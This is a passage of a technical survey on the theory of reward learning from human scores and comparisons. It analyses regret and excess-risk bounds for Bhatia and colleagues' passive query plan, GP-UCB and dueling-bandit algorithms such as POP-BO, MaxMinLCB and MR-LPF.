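An epistemic neural network produces a similar spread with one network. It takes the option $x$ and a random index $z$ and outputs a reward $r(x,z)$, so each value of $z$ defines a complete reward function. Training fits all of these functions to the same answers, while a fixed random component makes them differ where there are few answers. An ensemble is the special case in which $z$ identifies a member of the ensemble. In the common design, only a small added network depends on $z$, so many draws take little more computation than one pass through the main network.

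Both methods still depend on a choice of kernel. Kanagawa and colleagues note that very wide networks trained by gradient descent behave like kernel methods whose kernel, the neural tangent kernel, follows from the network's architecture. A designer who picks an architecture therefore also makes an assumption, usually unwritten, about which options should have similar rewards. The members of an ensemble normally share that architecture, so they can agree closely on a wrong reward.

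## Choosing all queries in advance: the doubly nonparametric bandit

The error bars of a Gaussian process fitted to scores do not depend on the values of those scores, so a designer can plan every query in advance. Bhatia and colleagues construct such a plan and prove how fast its excess risk falls as the number of queries grows. They also conclude that their passive plan does better than GP-UCB, the standard active algorithm for Gaussian process bandits, but later proofs have mostly overturned that conclusion.

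### Two function spaces and a known map

The framework has a space of policies $\mathbb{H}_\pi$ and a space of reward functions $\mathbb{H}_r$, each an RKHS with its own kernel. The value of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$ is

$$F(\pi, r) = \langle r, M\pi\rangle_{\mathbb{H}_r}$$

where $M$ is a linear map that the designer knows. In the driving example, $M\pi$ would hold the average speed and distance to other cars that policy $\pi$ produces, and $r$ would hold the driver's weights on them. Knowing $M$ means knowing how every policy behaves, for instance from a good simulator, so that only the weights remain to be learned.

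The formula is linear in both the reward and the policy. Linearity in the policy holds exactly if $\pi$ lists how often the policy produces each behaviour, because the average reward is then a weighted sum. It fails if $\pi$ lists the parameters of a neural network. Bhatia and colleagues consider linearity a weak restriction, since a great deal can be expressed linearly in an infinite-dimensional space.

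Each query returns a score for one policy, equal to $F(\pi, r^*)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$. The true reward function $r^*$ has norm 1, and every available policy has norm at most 1.

A function class is nonparametric if no fixed, finite list of parameters describes all its members. In an ordinary kernel bandit, the possible reward functions form such a class, but each option is a point described by a few numbers. In the doubly nonparametric bandit, the policies form a nonparametric class too. With $n$ queries, a designer can explore at most $n$ directions of an infinite-dimensional policy space, so they must choose which directions to leave unexplored.

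### From queries to excess risk

In this algorithm, the designer first selects $n$ policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and collects their scores, then fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the scores by kernel ridge regression with penalty $\lambda\|r\|^2$, and finally outputs the available policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest value under $\hat r$.

To see what an error in the reward model costs, write $M^*$ for the adjoint of $M$, which satisfies $\langle r, M\pi\rangle = \langle M^*r, \pi\rangle$ and so turns a reward function into a direction in policy space. The excess risk splits into three parts:

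$$\Delta(\hat\pi) = \langle M^*(r^*-\hat r), \pi^*\rangle + \langle M^*\hat r, \pi^*-\hat\pi\rangle + \langle M^*(\hat r - r^*), \hat\pi\rangle$$

The middle part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat r$. Each of the other two is at most $\|M^*(r^*-\hat r)\|$, because policies have norm at most 1. The excess risk is therefore at most $2\|M^*(r^*-\hat r)\|$. Errors in $\hat r$ that $M^*$ maps to zero don't add to the excess risk, because they don't change any policy's estimated value.

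Theorem 1 in the paper works out the expected square of this norm for any set of queries:

$$\mathbb{E}\|M^*(r^*-\hat r)\|^2 = \lambda^2\,\|M^*A^{-1}r^*\|^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\|M^*A^{-1}M\pi_i\|^2$$

$$A\,r = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \langle r, M\pi_i\rangle\, M\pi_i + \lambda r$$

The $\lambda^2$ term is the bias, which comes from the ridge penalty and from unqueried directions. The $\tau^2$ term is the variance, which comes from noise in the scores. The queries enter only through their covariance, $\Sigma_Q = \frac1n\sum_i \pi_i\pi_i^\top$, so their order doesn't matter and a designer can evaluate the variance term before making any queries. The bias also depends on the unknown $r^*$, so Bhatia and colleagues plan for the worst case.

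### Why the plan repeats a few queries

Rotating and rescaling both spaces simplifies the problem. In the new coordinates, policies and reward functions are ordinary lists of numbers whose squares sum to at most 1, and

$$F(\pi,r) = \sum_{j=1}^\infty \sqrt{\zeta_j}\; r_j\,\pi_j$$

The eigenvalues $\zeta_1\ge\zeta_2\ge\dots$ of $M^*M$ measure how much each direction can affect the value of a policy. Bhatia and colleagues mostly assume a power law, $\zeta_j \approx j^{-\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer directions matter.

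Their plan queries the top $J$ directions and repeats each query $n/J$ times. Theorem 1 then becomes a sum over directions:

$$\sum_{j\le J}\left[\Bigl(\tfrac{\lambda J}{\zeta_j+\lambda J}\Bigr)^2\zeta_j r_j^2 + \Bigl(\tfrac{\zeta_j}{\zeta_j+\lambda J}\Bigr)^2\tfrac{\tau^2J}{n}\right] + \sum_{j>J}\zeta_j r_j^2$$

The bias within the queried directions is at most $\lambda J/4$. The noise adds at most $\tau^2J^2/n$, because there are $J$ directions and each average of $n/J$ scores has variance $\tau^2J/n$. The unqueried directions add at most $\zeta_{J+1}$, which is roughly $J^{-\beta}$. Querying more directions reduces this last error but leaves fewer repetitions for each. The two balance at

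$$J = n^{1/(\beta+2)}, \qquad \lambda = n^{-(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

which makes the total squared error shrink like $n^{-\beta/(\beta+2)}$.

With $\beta=2$, $\tau=1$ and 10,000 queries, the plan queries ten directions a thousand times each. This bounds the noise error by 0.01 and the error from unqueried directions by 0.008. Querying a hundred directions a hundred times each would raise the bound on the noise error to 1. If the plan queried only two directions, the error from the unqueried ones could reach 0.11.

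The right $J$ depends on $\beta$, so the designer has to know $\beta$. If the true $\beta$ is 2 but the designer assumes 1 or 4, the squared error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. Cutting the error tenfold then takes a thousand times as many queries instead of a hundred times as many.

### How fast the excess risk falls

The excess risk caused by an error in the reward model depends on the shape of the policy set. Suppose there are two directions with $\zeta_1=1$ and $\zeta_2=0.25$, and the true reward is $r^*=(0.6, 0.8)$. The value of a policy is then $0.6\,\pi_1+0.4\,\pi_2$. If the policy set is the ball of all policies with norm at most 1, the best one earns 0.72. A designer who has learned the first direction perfectly and nothing about the second picks $(1,0)$, which earns 0.60. The reward model was wrong by 0.4, but the excess risk is only 0.12. The ball is smooth near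 its best point, so turning slightly away from that point loses little value, and halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. If the policy set has corners or contains only a few policies, a small error can change which policy looks best, and the loss is then proportional to the error.

Bhatia and colleagues accordingly prove two rates. If the policy set is the whole unit ball, the expected excess risk is of order

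$$n^{-\beta/(\beta+2)}$$

and for general policy sets it is of order

$$n^{-\beta/(2(\beta+2))}$$

For $\beta=2$, reducing excess risk tenfold takes 100 times as many queries on the unit ball and 10,000 times as many on a general policy set. (Section 4.3 of the paper misprints the unit-ball exponent as $\beta/(\beta+1)$, which would make it only 32 times. The paper's introduction and Corollary 1 both have $\beta/(\beta+2)$.)

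The general rate relies on the regularity assumption that, for each direction in the plan, the policy set contains a policy vector that points exactly along it and is not too short. This assumption is strong if $\pi$ lists how often each behaviour occurs, because frequencies cannot be negative and most eigendirections have entries of both signs.

The unit-ball rate has a weakness that the corollary does not mention. Its proof bounds the excess risk by

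$$\frac{\|M^*(r^*-\hat r)\|^2}{2\,\|M^*\hat r\|}$$

and the denominator can be tiny. Take the plan with ten directions and 10,000 queries, and a person whose reward lies entirely along direction 11. The scores contain nothing but noise, so the chosen policy earns 0, while the best policy would earn $1/11 = 0.09$. The unit-ball rate suggests an excess risk near 0.01. In general, a reward along the first unqueried direction gives an excess risk of about $J^{-\beta/2}$, which is exactly the slower, general rate. The faster rate therefore holds for a fixed reward as $n$ grows, but not with one constant for all rewards, as the corollary states it. The people for whom it fails are those who care about something the designer ranked as unimportant.

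### Is a larger reward class easier to learn?

Bhatia and colleagues also interpret their rates as scaling laws for the sizes of the policy and reward classes. Suppose the eigenvalues of the policy kernel decay like $j^{-\beta_\pi}$ and those of the reward kernel like $j^{-\beta_r}$, while $M$ multiplies direction $j$ by $j^{-\beta_M}$. A class is larger if its eigenvalues decay more slowly. The definition of $\zeta_j$ gives

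$$\beta = \beta_\pi + 2\beta_M - \beta_r$$

(The paper omits the 2, which makes no difference when $M$ is the identity.) A smaller policy class has a larger $\beta_\pi$ and therefore a better rate, because there is less to search.

Surprisingly, the formula implies that a larger reward class is easier to learn. The paper's explanation is that more reward functions then share similar optimal policies. According to the paper, the rate improves as the reward class grows, "($\beta_r$ increases)", but the parenthesis has the sign reversed, because a larger $\beta_r$ means a smaller class and a worse rate.

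The normalisation offers a simpler explanation. Written in the original coordinates, with $\nu_j$ for the factor by which $M$ multiplies direction $j$ and $\mu_{r,j}$ for the eigenvalues of the reward kernel, the value of a policy is

$$F(\pi,r) = \sum_j \frac{\nu_j\, r_j\,\pi_j}{\mu_{r,j}}$$

If a designer enlarges the reward class and keeps $M$ fixed, the later $\mu_{r,j}$ grow and the later directions contribute less to the value. The same policy under the same reward function then has a different value, so the problem is a different, easier one. To keep the original values, for example $F=\sum_j r_j\pi_j$, the designer must set $\nu_j=\mu_{r,j}$. Then $\beta=\beta_\pi+\beta_r$, and a larger reward class makes learning harder.

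Suppose $\beta_\pi=2$ and the designer enlarges the reward class by lowering $\beta_r$ from 1 to 0.5. The unit-ball exponent rises from 0.33 to 0.43 if $M$ is fixed as the identity, but it falls from 0.60 to 0.56 if the values are fixed. The calculation with fixed values seems the relevant one, because the value of a car's behaviour doesn't change when somebody adopts a more flexible reward model.

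### GP-UCB and its guarantees

The active algorithm in the comparison comes from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. The name GP-UCB stands for Gaussian process upper confidence bound. In each round, the algorithm picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate:

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \alpha_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

The first term is the reward that the model predicts for option $x$ from the scores so far. The second is the standard deviation of that prediction, multiplied by a factor $\alpha_t$ that sets how strongly uncertainty counts in an option's favour. In the example with two driving styles, after style A received one score of 1, A had mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.58, and B had mean 0.33 and standard deviation 0.91. The algorithm picks A again with $\alpha_t=0.5$ and tries B with $\alpha_t=2$, and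 its choice switches almost exactly at $\alpha_t=1$.

The proof relies on $\alpha_t$ being large enough that, with high probability, every true reward lies within $\alpha_t$ standard deviations of its estimate. The best option's reward is then at most the optimistic estimate of the option picked, so the loss in round $t$ is at most $2\alpha_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. A large loss is possible only when the learner was very uncertain about its pick, and in that case the new score removes much of the uncertainty. Adding up the rounds gives

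$$R_T \le 2\alpha_T\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}$$

and the sum of variances is at most a constant times the maximum information gain,

$$\Gamma(T) = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\tfrac12\log\det\bigl(I+\sigma^{-2}K\bigr)$$

This is the most information that $T$ noisy scores can provide about the reward function. For the two driving styles with noise variance 0.5, scoring each once provides 1.5 bits, while scoring A twice provides 1.2. In large problems $\Gamma(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, because later scores partly repeat information from earlier ones.

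If the reward function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, $\alpha_T$ needs to grow only logarithmically, and the cumulative regret is of order $\sqrt{T\,\Gamma(T)}$ up to logarithms. If the reward function is an arbitrary function of bounded RKHS norm, the proof requires $\alpha_T$ to grow like $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)}$, and the regret bound rises to $\Gamma(T)\sqrt T$. The difference matters because the second bound can grow like $T$ or faster even when the first does not, and a bound that large does not rule out the learner losing the same amount in every round.

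The constants in the theory are very conservative. For RKHS functions, Srinivas and colleagues' theorem uses $\alpha_t^2 = 2B+300\,\Gamma(t)\log^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ bounds the squared norm and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. In round 100 with $\delta=0.1$, this makes $\alpha_t$ more than 300 times $\sqrt{\Gamma(t)}$, so the algorithm almost always queries the most uncertain option. The formula for random draws gives a smaller $\alpha_t$, about 6 in round 100 of their synthetic test with 1,000 options, and dividing $\alpha_t^2$ by 5 still improved the algorithm's performance. On readings from 46 temperature sensors and 357 traffic sensors, GP-UCB did at least as well as older rules without guarantees, but none of these tests involved human judgements.

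### The comparison on reward learning

To apply GP-UCB to their own framework, Bhatia and colleagues compute an information gain of about $T^{1/(\beta+1)}$ and insert it into the bound $\Gamma(T)\sqrt T$. Dividing by the number of rounds gives an excess risk of order

$$n^{-(\beta-1)/(2(\beta+1))}$$

For $\beta=2$, a tenfold reduction takes a million times as many queries with GP-UCB, compared with 100 times as many for the passive plan on the unit ball. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing upper bounds, but believe the difference is due to a better algorithm and not a gap in the analysis of GP-UCB.

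Much of it was a gap in the analysis. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, leave the algorithm as it is but let the ridge penalty $\rho$ grow with the number of rounds, where earlier proofs had kept it constant. Their bound is of order

$$\Gamma_\rho(T)\sqrt T + \sqrt{\rho\,\Gamma_\rho(T)\,T}$$

where $\Gamma_\rho$ is the information gain computed with noise variance $\rho$. A larger penalty lowers the information gain but adds bias. In Bhatia and colleagues' framework $\Gamma_\rho(T)$ is about $(T/\rho)^{1/(\beta+1)}$, and choosing $\rho=T^{1/(\beta+2)}$ balances the two terms. The resulting excess risk is of order $n^{-\beta/(2(\beta+2))}$, which is exactly the passive plan's rate on general policy sets. For $\beta=2$, the million falls to 10,000. The passive plan keeps its advantage on the unit ball, subject to the weakness described above.

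### Gaussian process bandits as a special case

In a Gaussian process bandit, an option is a point $x$ and the learner wants to maximise an unknown function $f$ over such points. To fit this into their framework, Bhatia and colleagues lay a grid of $N$ points over the options and let $K$ be the kernel matrix of the grid. The reward function becomes the list of values $(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_N))$, with squared norm $f^\top K^{-1}f$. The policy "choose $x_i$" becomes the column $k_i$ of the kernel matrix, and the map $M$ is the identity. The value of that policy is then

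$$\langle f, k_i\rangle = f^\top K^{-1}k_i = f(x_i)$$

as it should be. With the inner product $k_i^\top K^{-2}k_j$, all the policies have norm 1 and are at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues $\zeta_j$ turn out to be the eigenvalues of $K$ itself. A rougher kernel, which has a larger reward class, therefore has a smaller $\beta$ and a slower rate, so in this special case a larger reward class is indeed harder to learn.

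For a Matérn kernel on $d$ features, the decay is $\beta=1+2\nu/d$. With $d=2$ and $\nu=2.5$, $\beta=3.5$ and the general rate would be $n^{-0.32}$. The grid slows this rate, because adding points increases the error bound but using too few may miss the best option. With the best compromise, the excess risk is of order $n^{-0.18}$.

There also seems to be a hole in the proof. The paper asserts that the regularity assumption holds because each $k_i$ is an eigenvector of the policy space. But the plan needs policies along the eigenvectors of $K$, and a single option points along one of those only if that eigenvector has a single nonzero entry. For all the options to qualify, $K$ would have to be diagonal, with every reward unrelated to every other. In the example with two driving styles,

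$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The plan would start by requesting a noisy score of $f(A)+f(B)$, whereas a person scores A or B. Scoring every grid point equally often does cover all the directions, but the noise variance in each is then $N/J$ times what the plan assumes. So the exponent of 0.18 still needs a proof.

### Matérn kernels after the later proofs

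To compare with GP-UCB, Bhatia and colleagues convert excess risk into cumulative regret. The learner explores according to the passive plan, then commits to the best policy found. If the excess risk shrinks like $n^{-a}$, the best exploration length gives regret of order $T^{1/(1+a)}$. For $d=2$ and $\nu=2.5$, the passive plan's regret exponent is 0.84. In the paper's table of regret bounds, GP-UCB's exponent is 1.05, which is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

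That figure for GP-UCB relies on Srinivas and colleagues' original bound on the information gain. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, had already found a much tighter one. They keep the $D$ directions with the largest kernel eigenvalues, bound the information in those by roughly $D\log T$ and the rest by $T$ times the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, and choose $D$ to balance the two. For the Matérn kernel this gives

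$$\Gamma(T) \approx T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$$

up to logarithms. For $d=2$ and $\nu=2.5$, the exponent of the information gain drops from 0.55 to 0.29, and the regret exponent of GP-UCB drops to 0.79. The table in Bhatia and colleagues' paper uses the tighter bound for a different algorithm, SupKernelUCB, but not for GP-UCB. With the same bound in both rows, GP-UCB would already have beaten the passive plan in this example.

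Whitehouse and colleagues' proof lowers the regret bound for GP-UCB further, to $T^{(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)}$, an exponent of 0.72 in the example. A little algebra shows that this exponent is smaller than Bhatia and colleagues' for every dimension and smoothness their corollary covers.

A different passive plan does much better than theirs. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021) studies an algorithm that always queries the option with the largest posterior variance and then returns the one with the highest posterior mean. The variances depend on the past queries but not on their answers, so a designer can write down the whole sequence in advance. The algorithm is closely related to D-optimal design in statistics. Its excess risk for the Matérn kernel is of order $n^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}$, or $n^{-0.36}$ in the example. Reducing excess risk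 tenfold then takes about 630 times as many queries, compared with about 270,000 times as many at $n^{-0.18}$.

Because the queries are fixed in advance, they are independent of the noise in the answers, so the proof can use tighter error bars. If earlier answers influenced later queries, so would the noise in those answers, and the known error bars for an arbitrary RKHS function would be wider by a factor of about $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)}$.

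| Method | Regret exponent for $d=2$, $\nu=2.5$ |
|---|---|
| GP-UCB, as listed by Bhatia and colleagues | 1.05 |
| Bhatia and colleagues' passive plan, then commit | 0.84 |
| GP-UCB with the tighter information gain | 0.79 |
| Largest variance first, then commit | 0.74 |
| π-GP-UCB, a variant that fits separate models to small regions | 0.73 |
| GP-UCB with Whitehouse and colleagues' penalty | 0.72 |
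| SupKernelUCB, a variant that queries in independent batches | 0.64 |

No algorithm can improve on a cumulative regret of $n^{0.64}$ by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. The corresponding limit for excess risk is $n^{-0.36}$, and always querying the option with the largest variance attains it. So if people give scores and the kernel is right, a designer who only cares about the final policy cannot get a better exponent by adapting queries to the answers. Adaptive querying can still help by a constant factor or on easier reward functions. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues say that neither their theory nor their experiments show that their algorithm is better in practice. For cumulative regret, adapting to the answers seems to help, because a passive learner keeps querying options already known to be bad.

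Researchers disagree about whether GP-UCB can reach 0.64. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that it cannot, partly because a result by Tor Lattimore rules out the sharper error bars that the usual proof would need. *On Improved Regret Bounds In Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (2024) gives a bound for GP-UCB within a factor of $\log T$ of the lower limit. This bound and Lattimore's result can both hold, because his result rules out only one way of proving such a bound. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that algorithms designed for smooth functions in general also reach the limit for every $\nu>0$, so kernel regression is not required.

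The regret bound is better if the reward function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that GP-UCB then has regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. Random draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS, but this bound is for typical draws, while the exponent 0.64 is for the worst function in the class. A designer has to decide whether a person's values are better described as a typical draw or as the worst function in the class.

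### The simulation

Bhatia and colleagues test their plan in one simulation, where a program answers queries exactly as the theory assumes. Policies and reward functions are long lists of numbers, $M$ is the identity, $\beta$ is 0.75 and the noise variance is 0.01. For the unit ball, the theory predicts an excess risk of order $n^{-0.27}$. Averaged over ten runs with 256 to 4,096 queries, the observed rate was $n^{-0.28}$, so sixteen times as many queries cut the excess risk by slightly more than half.

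In another test, they raised the dimension from 32 to 8,192. The excess risk levelled off as the dimension grew, and it levelled off at a lower value when there were more queries. This supports the main qualitative claim, that the number of useful directions matters more than the total number.

The paper conjectures that its bound is tight in the worst case because the exponents match closely. The evidence is thin, since the paper reports only one value of $\beta$ and draws the true reward at random, and a random reward is unlikely to lie mostly along the few directions where the unit-ball rate fails.

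### What the framework leaves out

The plan repeats each query many times and assumes the noise is independent each time. A person who has scored a drive once will probably remember the score, so the thousandth repetition will add nothing. Asking a thousand different people makes the noise more independent, but the average score then describes the group rather than any one person.

The designer must also be able to show any policy from the start, including good ones, which Christiano and colleagues could not do in Pong. With a real robot, or with a policy that first has to be trained, the set of policies a designer can show grows during learning, and the theory does not cover this. It also does not cover an uncertain $M$, as when a simulator predicts a car's behaviour imperfectly, or a reward function outside the assumed class.

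Finally, the theory requires scores, while most reward learning uses comparisons, which provide different information. In the example with two driving styles, the eigenvector $(1,-1)$ corresponds to $f(A)-f(B)$. Comparing A and B provides direct information about this difference, which no single score measures, but none about the direction $(1,1)$, which the plan would query first.

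## Regret bounds when the learner sees only comparisons

The guarantees for GP-UCB and for Bhatia and colleagues' passive plan assume that people give scores. If people only compare options, the learner picks two each round and finds out only which one won, which is called the dueling bandit problem. The regret of the best current algorithm for this problem grows at the same rate as with scores, but the proof applies only after a number of comparisons that can be astronomically large.

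### From a short list to a continuum

Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced the problem in 2009. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that this work dealt with convex functions, where a learner can compare nearby points to estimate which direction leads to improvement. On other functions, this method can get stuck at a local optimum. The version with a finite list of options followed in 2012.

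When the list of options is short, a learner can estimate the win probability of every pair, often by running a kind of tournament. The number of pairs grows from 45 for ten options to 499,500 for 1,000. These methods treat the options as unrelated, so their regret bounds grow without limit as the list gets longer.

Without a reward function, it may be unclear which option is best. Suppose option A beats B and C 51 percent of the time each, and B always beats C. A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option more than half the time. But B has the higher Borda score, or average win rate, at 74.5 percent compared with 51 percent for A. This conflict can't arise under the Bradley–Terry model, because a higher reward improves an option's chances against every opponent.

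The kernelised versions assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward function lies in a known RKHS with norm at most $B$. With the dueling kernel, a comparison of two drives also provides information about similar drives.

### What a pair costs

If the learner shows people the options $x_t$ and $x'_t$ in round $t$, both count towards its regret:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(x^*\succ x_t)+P(x^*\succ x'_t)-1}{2}$$

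Showing the best option against itself gives zero regret. Showing it against an option whose reward is 1 lower gives a regret of 0.12, and no pair gives more than 0.5. One can also measure regret as the loss in reward, $f(x^*)-\tfrac12[f(x_t)+f(x'_t)]$. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the loss in reward is between 4 and 20 times the loss in probability, so regret grows at the same rate under either measure.

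The maximum information gain $\Gamma(T)$ is now defined over pairs, using the dueling kernel instead of the ordinary one. It is the most information that $T$ noisy readings of reward differences could give. Actual comparisons give less, but $\Gamma(T)$ still measures how complex the problem is.

*Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) shows that the dueling kernel expresses the same functions as the original kernel, apart from a constant added to the reward. Its eigenvalues are twice as large, so $\Gamma(T)$ still grows like $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ for a Matérn kernel on $d$ features, and only like $(\log T)^{d+1}$ for a squared exponential kernel. With two features and $\nu=2.5$, a hundred times as many comparisons multiply the Matérn term by 3.7.

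### Playing against random opponents

An early way to handle kernels was to turn comparisons into scores. The learner picks an option $x$ and compares it with a random opponent. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the average estimates the Borda score of $x$, which is its probability of beating a random opponent. An ordinary bandit algorithm can then maximise this score.

This requires the extra assumption that the kernel can express the Borda score, which doesn't follow from its being able to express the reward. Xu and colleagues also point out that earlier guarantees of this kind count regret only for the first option of each pair, and that the regret of the random opponents grows in proportion to $T$.

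Random opponents are also often too weak to show which of the best options is better. Suppose two options earn 5 and 4 while nearly all the others earn −5. The top two then beat a random opponent 99.995 and 99.988 percent of the time. The learner needs about 28,000 comparisons of each option for that difference to equal one standard error. If it compares the two directly, the better one wins 73 percent of the time, and about five comparisons give the same precision.

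### POP-BO: comparing each option with the last one

The algorithm of Xu and colleagues, POP-BO, keeps a set of plausible reward functions. It finds the function that makes the recorded answers most probable, then adds every function whose log-likelihood falls short of that maximum by no more than a set margin. In each round it does three things:

1. It takes the option chosen in the previous round as the opponent $x'_t$.
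2. It searches all options and all plausible reward functions for the $x_t$ and $\tilde f_t$ with the largest advantage $\tilde f_t(x_t)-\tilde f_t(x'_t)$.
3. It asks for a comparison of $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and updates the set.

If the true reward function $f$ is in the set, the advantage found in step 2 is at least $f(x^*)-f(x'_t)$. Subtracting $f(x_t)-f(x'_t)$ from both gives

$$f(x^*)-f(x_t)\le\bigl[\tilde f_t(x_t)-\tilde f_t(x'_t)\bigr]-\bigl[f(x_t)-f(x'_t)\bigr]$$

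The loss is therefore at most the error in the predicted difference for the pair people are about to compare. When the loss is large, their answer will probably be informative. Each option serves once as the new option and once as the opponent, so bounding the loss of the new options bounds the total regret.

Reusing the last option also saves effort when each trial is slow. Xu and colleagues give the example of office workers comparing room temperatures. The workers still remember the previous setting, so they need to experience only one new setting for each comparison.

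The weakness is that the margin has to grow like $\sqrt t$ for the proof to work, which leads to a regret bound of order $(\Gamma(T)\,T)^{3/4}$. In a demonstration with up to 15 comparisons, Xu and colleagues fixed the margin at 1.

### MaxMinLCB: a leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues choose the two options jointly, as a game. Their algorithm, MaxMinLCB, uses a lower confidence bound on the probability that $x$ beats $x'$:

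$$\mathrm{LCB}_t(x,x')=\ell\bigl(h_t(x,x')\bigr)-b_t\,s_t(x,x')$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic function, $h_t$ is the estimated reward difference, $s_t$ is its error bar and $b_t$ sets the confidence level. The leader picks the option whose worst lower bound is highest. The follower then picks the opponent that makes this bound as low as possible.

For example, suppose the model predicts that A beats B with probability 0.55, give or take 0.1, and beats C with probability 0.7, give or take 0.3. A's lower bounds are then 0.45 against B and 0.40 against C. If B and C each have a worst case below 0.40, the leader picks A, and the follower picks C because so little is known about it. Once the uncertainty about C drops to 0.1, A's lower bound against C rises to 0.6 and the follower switches to B, the closest rival.

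The regret bound is of order $\Gamma(T)\,\kappa^2\sqrt T$, where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. Pásztor and colleagues call their bound rate-optimal. This is true up to logarithmic factors for the squared exponential kernel, but not for Matérn kernels, where $\Gamma(T)$ grows like a power of $T$. As with GP-UCB, adapting the queries to earlier answers increases the bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)}$.

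### MR-LPF: uncertain pairs in rounds

Kayal and colleagues' algorithm, MR-LPF, avoids this factor by dividing the comparisons into a few long rounds. It starts with all options and, in each round, repeatedly queries the pair of surviving options with the largest error bar. As in the largest-variance plan for scores, these queries don't depend on the round's answers, so tighter error bars are valid.

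At the end of each round, the algorithm fits a reward model to that round's answers alone. It then removes every option that is unlikely to be the best. An option $x$ stays only if, for every surviving $x'$, the upper confidence bound on the probability that $x$ beats $x'$ is at least 0.5.

The first round has $N_1=\sqrt T$ comparisons and the later ones have $N_r=\sqrt{N_{r-1}T}$, rounded up. For $T=10{,}000$ the lengths are 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625, with a last round for the remaining 112. After a round of length $N_{r-1}$, every surviving option is within about $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)/N_{r-1}}$ of the best, so the next round loses at most about

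$$N_r\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma(T)}{N_{r-1}}}=\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$$

With these round lengths, every round after the first adds about the same amount of regret. The number of rounds grows only like $\log\log T$, so the total regret is also of order $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$, up to logarithms.

The table gives the power of $T$ in each bound for two features, ignoring logarithms. An exponent of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

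| Algorithm | Regret bound | Matérn, $\nu=1.5$ | Matérn, $\nu=2.5$ | Squared exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | $(\Gamma(T)\,T)^{3/4}$ | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| MaxMinLCB | $\Gamma(T)\,\kappa^2\sqrt T$ | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| MR-LPF | $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$ | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Kayal and colleagues also compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB in simulations on artificial reward functions and restaurant ratings. MR-LPF had lower regret on every test, averaged over 60 runs. It performs poorly in the early rounds because it explores widely, then improves sharply each time it eliminates options.

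### The penalty for lopsided comparisons

If one drive is excellent and the other ends in a crash, everybody prefers the first, so the answer gives very little information about how much better it is. With a reward difference of 9, the worse option wins about 12 times in 100,000 comparisons. With a difference of 10, it wins about 5 times. Distinguishing these two cases takes tens of thousands of answers, whereas a few dozen can distinguish a difference of 0 from a difference of 1. A kernel model needs the size of such differences to predict the rewards of options that nobody has seen.

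The inverse slope $\kappa$ from Kayal and colleagues' error bars measures how bad this can get. If $D$ is the largest reward difference between any two options,

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\ell'(D)}=e^{D}+2+e^{-D}$$

For $D=5$, $\kappa$ is 150. For rewards between −5 and 5, $D=10$ and $\kappa$ exceeds 22,000, so the $\kappa^2$ in MaxMinLCB's bound is about 485 million.

MR-LPF's bound contains no $\kappa$, because the algorithm stops comparing good options with bad ones. If the first round is long enough, each of any two surviving options beats the other with probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Their rewards then differ by at most 1.1, and the inverse slope is at most 16/3, so the proof can replace $\kappa$ with 6 from the second round on.

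The proof therefore needs $T$ to exceed a threshold $T_0$ determined by $\kappa$. Up to logarithms, $\sqrt{T_0}$ must exceed a constant times $\kappa^2\,\Gamma(\sqrt{T_0})$. For 1,000 options with rewards between −5 and 5, an allowed failure probability of 10 percent and a regularisation parameter $\lambda$ of 1, $T_0$ is above $10^{21}$ comparisons. With rewards between −1 and 1, it is still above a billion.

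MaxMinLCB's bound has much the same problem. Regret can never exceed $T/2$, and $\Gamma(T)\,\kappa^2\sqrt T$ falls below that only when $T$ exceeds $4\kappa^4\,\Gamma(T)^2$. Both guarantees become informative only after a number of comparisons proportional to $\kappa^4$, and MR-LPF's theoretical advantage lies beyond that point. Its good results in simulation suggest that the threshold reflects the proof more than the algorithm's actual performance.

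Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, published in September 2026, attack the same problem, which they call saturation. They explain why both options in a pair have to be good. Let $R_t=2r(x^*)-r(a)-r(b)$ be the combined loss of options $a$ and $b$. Neither option can beat $x^*$, so

$$|r(a)-r(b)|\le R_t$$

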